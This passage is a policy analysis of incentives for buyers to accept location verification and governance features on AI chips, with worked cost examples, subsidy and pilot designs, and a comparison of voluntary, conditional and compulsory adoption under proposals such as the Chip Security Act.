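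Nvidia already gives cloud partners in Southeast Asia preferred access to chips if they enrol in Fleet Intelligence. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia has also removed half of the Asian companies from its list of pre-approved buyers, which makes a place on the list more valuable. If a six-month wait uses up an eighth of a chip's four-year useful life, avoiding it is worth about $6,250 on a chip that would earn $50,000 over those four years. The customers who wait longer as a result bear that cost. The reward loses its value when chips are no longer scarce.

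### Benefits that come with the feature

Fleet Intelligence is free and gives operators fault alerts, records of past performance and an inventory of their chips, according to Converge Digest. If it prevented one day of lost work per chip each year, it would add about $140 to the earnings of a chip that makes $50,000 over its life. That could persuade a buyer who hardly minds monitoring, but not one for whom monitoring is a $10,000 burden.

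Confidential computing could be worth more. It encrypts data and AI models while a chip is using them, and lets a customer check that the protection is on before sending anything. A cloud company that could charge banks and hospitals 2% more for this would earn an extra $1,000 per chip. Petrie and colleagues describe FlexHEG as an extended form of confidential computing, so the same hardware could protect the owner and enforce rules. But Nvidia already sells confidential computing on the H100 without compulsory location checks. Bundling it with those checks would win over privacy-minded buyers only if they couldn't get the protection separately.

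Theft protection would be a better selling point if the owner controlled it. A chip lock could work like Apple's Activation Lock, with the data centre holding the key instead of Nvidia or a regulator. It would not stop an owner from selling the chips to smugglers, and it would be of little benefit to data centres that already have guards and little theft.

Proof of location can also reduce legal risk. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests that owners could use it to show that their chips have not been diverted, which would make compliance easier. Greenberg Traurig's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2025) warns that even a data centre outside the US that only houses other companies' servers may be liable for restricted chips on its premises. Operators of such data centres therefore have good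 reason to prefer tenants whose chips have location verification.

Tom's Hardware reports that the landlord of a Malaysian data centre ended Megaspeed's lease in April 2026. Megaspeed, a Singapore company, is suspected of diversion and is under American and Singaporean investigation. The landlord gave the 68.4 megawatts of capacity, enough for roughly 30,000 B300s, to another cloud company. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the landlord may have ended the lease for another reason.

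Lenders and insurers could offer better terms for chips with verified locations, for similar reasons. A lender can't easily seize chips that have disappeared into China, and an insurer might recover stolen chips more often if the chips reported their location. Some American states require discounts on car insurance for anti-theft devices, but it isn't clear whether any lender or insurer yet does this for AI chips. If a buyer borrowed $21,000 for each chip and repaid it in four equal yearly instalments, an interest rate one percentage point lower would save about $525. That would offset the cautious buyer's $500 burden in the stockpiling example, but only about a twentieth of the privacy-minded buyer's.

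### Subsidies and pilots

Location checks are cheap to fund. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that BIS would need ten more employees to carry out the Act, at a cost of $12 million through 2031. That figure excludes most of the chipmakers' costs, because the office does not count the conditions of an export licence as a new mandate. Even so, the earlier estimates of server and software costs suggest that a government could fund the whole system for tens of millions of dollars a year.

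Paying buyers to accept the check would cost far more. A subsidy of $500 per chip, enough to offset the cautious buyer's burden, would cost $500 million for every million chips, and offsetting a burden of $10,000 per chip would cost $10 billion.

A subsidy doesn't always have to cover the whole burden. The privacy-minded buyer will pay up to $11,000 for an ungoverned chip, so if a foreign maker sells one for $8,000, a subsidy of just over $3,000 makes the governed chip the better purchase. The government would have to pay it on every governed chip, because it can't tell which buyers need persuading. That would cost about $3 billion for a million chips. If only 10% of buyers had the burden, the government would spend about $30,000 for each chip whose buyer changed their mind, which is as much as the chip costs.

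A subsidy might not make governed chips any cheaper for buyers. Nvidia already has customers waiting, so it could raise its price by the amount of the subsidy and still sell every chip, in which case the taxpayers' money would go to Nvidia.

A pilot would be a better use of public money because it could show how large the burden is. The government could randomly assign buyers of 10,000 chips to four equal groups and offer them $0, $500, $2,000 or $5,000 per chip to turn on a governance feature, which would cost $18.75 million if everyone accepted. The share of buyers who accepted each offer would show how many have burdens below that amount. If the government audited all the buyers' chips, the pilot could also serve as the test for selection described earlier.

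A larger programme could subsidise computing instead of chips. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, considers offering subsidised access to monitored cloud services where governments restrict AI. Universities and small companies that need only occasional computing might accept monitoring in return for a lower price. Gomes expects this to keep more activity where auditors can see it, though people determined to avoid oversight would still leave. This is a policy argument, and Gomes does not measure the effect.

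### Making ungoverned chips more expensive to own

Nvidia says it provides no service or support for diverted systems, and that running them without support makes no technical or economic sense. Refusing support should reduce what buyers will pay for a smuggled chip, because they may lose the use of a chip they can't get repaired or updated.

Independent repair shops have weakened this threat. Reuters reported in July 2025 that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing Nvidia's AI chips, mainly H100s and A100s. One repaired up to 500 a month, and a repair typically cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $2,800). If smuggled chips failed ten times as often as those at the American supercomputing centre, a buyer who had to replace the failed ones could expect to lose about $5,400 per chip over four years. If a shop could fix every fault for $2,800, the expected loss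 would fall to about $500. In practice, shops can't fix everything, and newer, more tightly integrated systems may be harder to repair.

Refusing to supply software for diverted chips also has limited effect. Anyone can download Nvidia's CUDA software, and popular open-source AI tools such as PyTorch work with it. Nvidia can withhold technical advice and paid software, but it can't easily tell whether a driver download is for a diverted chip. Owners can also keep old versions, as cryptocurrency miners did to avoid Nvidia's mining limit. The refusal matters most when a new model needs software that doesn't work with the old version.

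Nvidia could make its software require proof that a chip is lawfully owned, but this would burden honest owners about as much as a renewable licence would.

Most legacy chips are legal, so ending support for all of them would punish many owners who bought them before any governance feature existed. Nvidia eventually ends support for old chips anyway. In August 2025, it released a version of CUDA without support for the V100, a data-centre chip from 2017. If Nvidia treats the A100 the same way, new versions will stop supporting it around 2028. Ending support sooner would make legacy chips less attractive, but could also persuade buyers that Huawei is a safer supplier.

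Even when refusing support raises the cost of running legacy chips, evaders may not bear that cost. Suppose it adds $5,000 per chip in the earlier market, where the 100 legacy chips sold for $11,000 each. The privacy-minded buyers will then pay $5,000 less, so the price falls to $6,000. Evaders pay $5,000 less for the chip and $5,000 more to run it, so the owners who sell the chips bear the whole loss.

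Removing legacy chips from the market would do more. If the government bought and scrapped 50 of the 100, the price of the rest would rise to $21,000 and ten of the 60 evaders would go without a chip. At that price, the purchase would cost $1.05 million, or $105,000 for each evader it stopped. If a foreign maker sold equivalent chips for $15,000, those ten evaders would buy them.

Controls on chipmaking equipment could make the foreign chips more expensive too. The Match Act, which the Senate has included in its defence bill, would pressure American allies to restrict the sale of advanced chipmaking machines to China and their maintenance there. Supporters argue that this would make it harder for China to develop chips that compete with Nvidia's (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026, *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO*). Most of the cost would fall on toolmakers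 outside the US, such as ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan, which would lose sales.

Refusing to sell new chips could be more persuasive than refusing to repair old ones. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after some inspections of shipments were blocked, The Korea Times reports. Huang said Nvidia had not found proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips to China. A company that expects to gain $20,000 from each of 1,000 new chips a year would lose $20 million a year if Nvidia stopped selling to it. This threat works only on companies that want more Nvidia chips and can't get them through someone else.

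Enforcement can reach buyers that don't need Nvidia's support or future chips. Catching more diverted shipments raises the smuggler's break-even price, and penalties for using chips unlawfully raise the buyer's expected loss. These measures affect evaders more than other buyers only if authorities target the forbidden use or the illegal shipment, rather than penalising everyone who owns an old chip.

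### Why it helps to keep privacy-minded buyers

An incentive that doesn't persuade any evaders to buy governed chips can still help inspectors find them. Suppose a foreign maker sells any number of ungoverned chips for $8,000 each. In the earlier example, 60 evaders and 80 privacy-minded buyers choose them. If governed chips come with a benefit worth $4,000, the privacy-minded buyers will pay no more than $7,000 for a foreign chip, so all 80 return to governed chips, while the 60 evaders keep choosing foreign ones. If inspectors have time to visit 30 owners of ungoverned chips, they can expect to find 30 evaders instead of about 13.

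A real group of owners would never consist entirely of evaders, so possession would still be a reason to inspect, not to punish.

If the only ungoverned chips are a fixed stock of legacy chips, the same benefit can help evaders by lowering the price. With 100 chips for sale, the price falls from $11,000 to $7,000. The 60 evaders and 40 of the privacy-minded buyers still buy them, but each evader saves $4,000. Incentives therefore work better when a maker sells ungoverned chips at a steady price than when buyers compete for a limited stock. In the second case, regulators could buy some of the stock to keep the price from falling.

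Barnett points out that even if most chips are monitored, too many can remain outside the system. Training one of the largest AI models may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips. If 95% of ten million chips had working governance features, the other 500,000 would be enough for at least five such projects, provided someone could gather them in one place or train across several sites. A regulator concerned about large training projects would need to know how many ungoverned chips one group could assemble, as well as their share of the total.

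### Voluntary, conditional or compulsory

Whether adoption is voluntary, conditional or compulsory determines what a buyer loses by refusing a governance feature. The table compares the three, with examples from current practice and proposals.

| Form of adoption | Example | What a buyer loses by refusing | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Fleet Intelligence for most customers | Free monitoring and other benefits | None needed |
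| Conditional | High Security certification | Up to 1,500 chips a year of extra quota | 60 days for location checks, ten months for limits on use |
| Compulsory | Chip Security Act | Access to covered new chips that lack a security mechanism | Up to one year for basic mechanisms, about four years for stronger ones |

A voluntary feature keeps honest customers who dislike monitoring from going to a foreign maker, because they can buy the same American chip without it. Evaders can do so too, so the feature does little to restrain them. Enrolment can still show which benefits customers value and whether the feature works reliably.

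Customers can refuse a conditional feature, but they lose the reward if they do. The effect depends on how much they want the reward, so it is strongest on companies that need more chips than the ordinary quota allows. Regulators can also reward a stronger feature before every chipmaker can supply it. The burden of proof could favour large companies, though, because Nvidia can afford a long certification process more easily than a small rival.

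If a feature is compulsory, buyers cannot avoid it by choosing another American chipmaker. The Chip Security Act would also require chipmakers to tell the government when they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. Shepardson and colleagues expect this requirement to create new costs for Nvidia. Buyers who want to evade the feature could still turn to legacy chips, foreign chips or the grey market, and some privacy-minded buyers would do the same unless the feature placed little burden on them.

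Burga accepts requiring location checks that existing chips can already perform, but warns against requiring features that still need years of research. A rushed requirement could slow chips down or make them much more expensive. This risk is a good reason to require basic location checks and use larger quotas to encourage stronger features. The warning also casts doubt on Burga's own ten-month date for limits on use, which seems realistic only for simple limits.

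The Chip Security Act's schedule for stronger mechanisms is much slower. Rehman notes that the March 2026 text gives the Commerce Secretary two years to assess them and up to two more to require them. The original bill required the Secretary to impose the mechanisms the assessment found appropriate ("shall"), while the later text only permits it ("may"). A chipmaker could therefore spend four years preparing for a requirement the Secretary never imposes, or decide not to prepare.

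Congress may not pass the Act. Marketplace reports that on 3 December the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the chip measures before Congress would pass at up to 65%.

If Congress does pass it, the one-year limit for basic checks is a maximum, and Rehman wants the Commerce Department to act much sooner. Software-based location checks could probably start within a few months on chips that already support them, leaving buyers less time to stock up beforehand. Hardware changes need longer notice because chipmakers have to design and test them before production. Buyers can use that time to stockpile chips without them, so regulators could offer a larger quota for the improved chips as soon as they are available, before the changes become mandatory.
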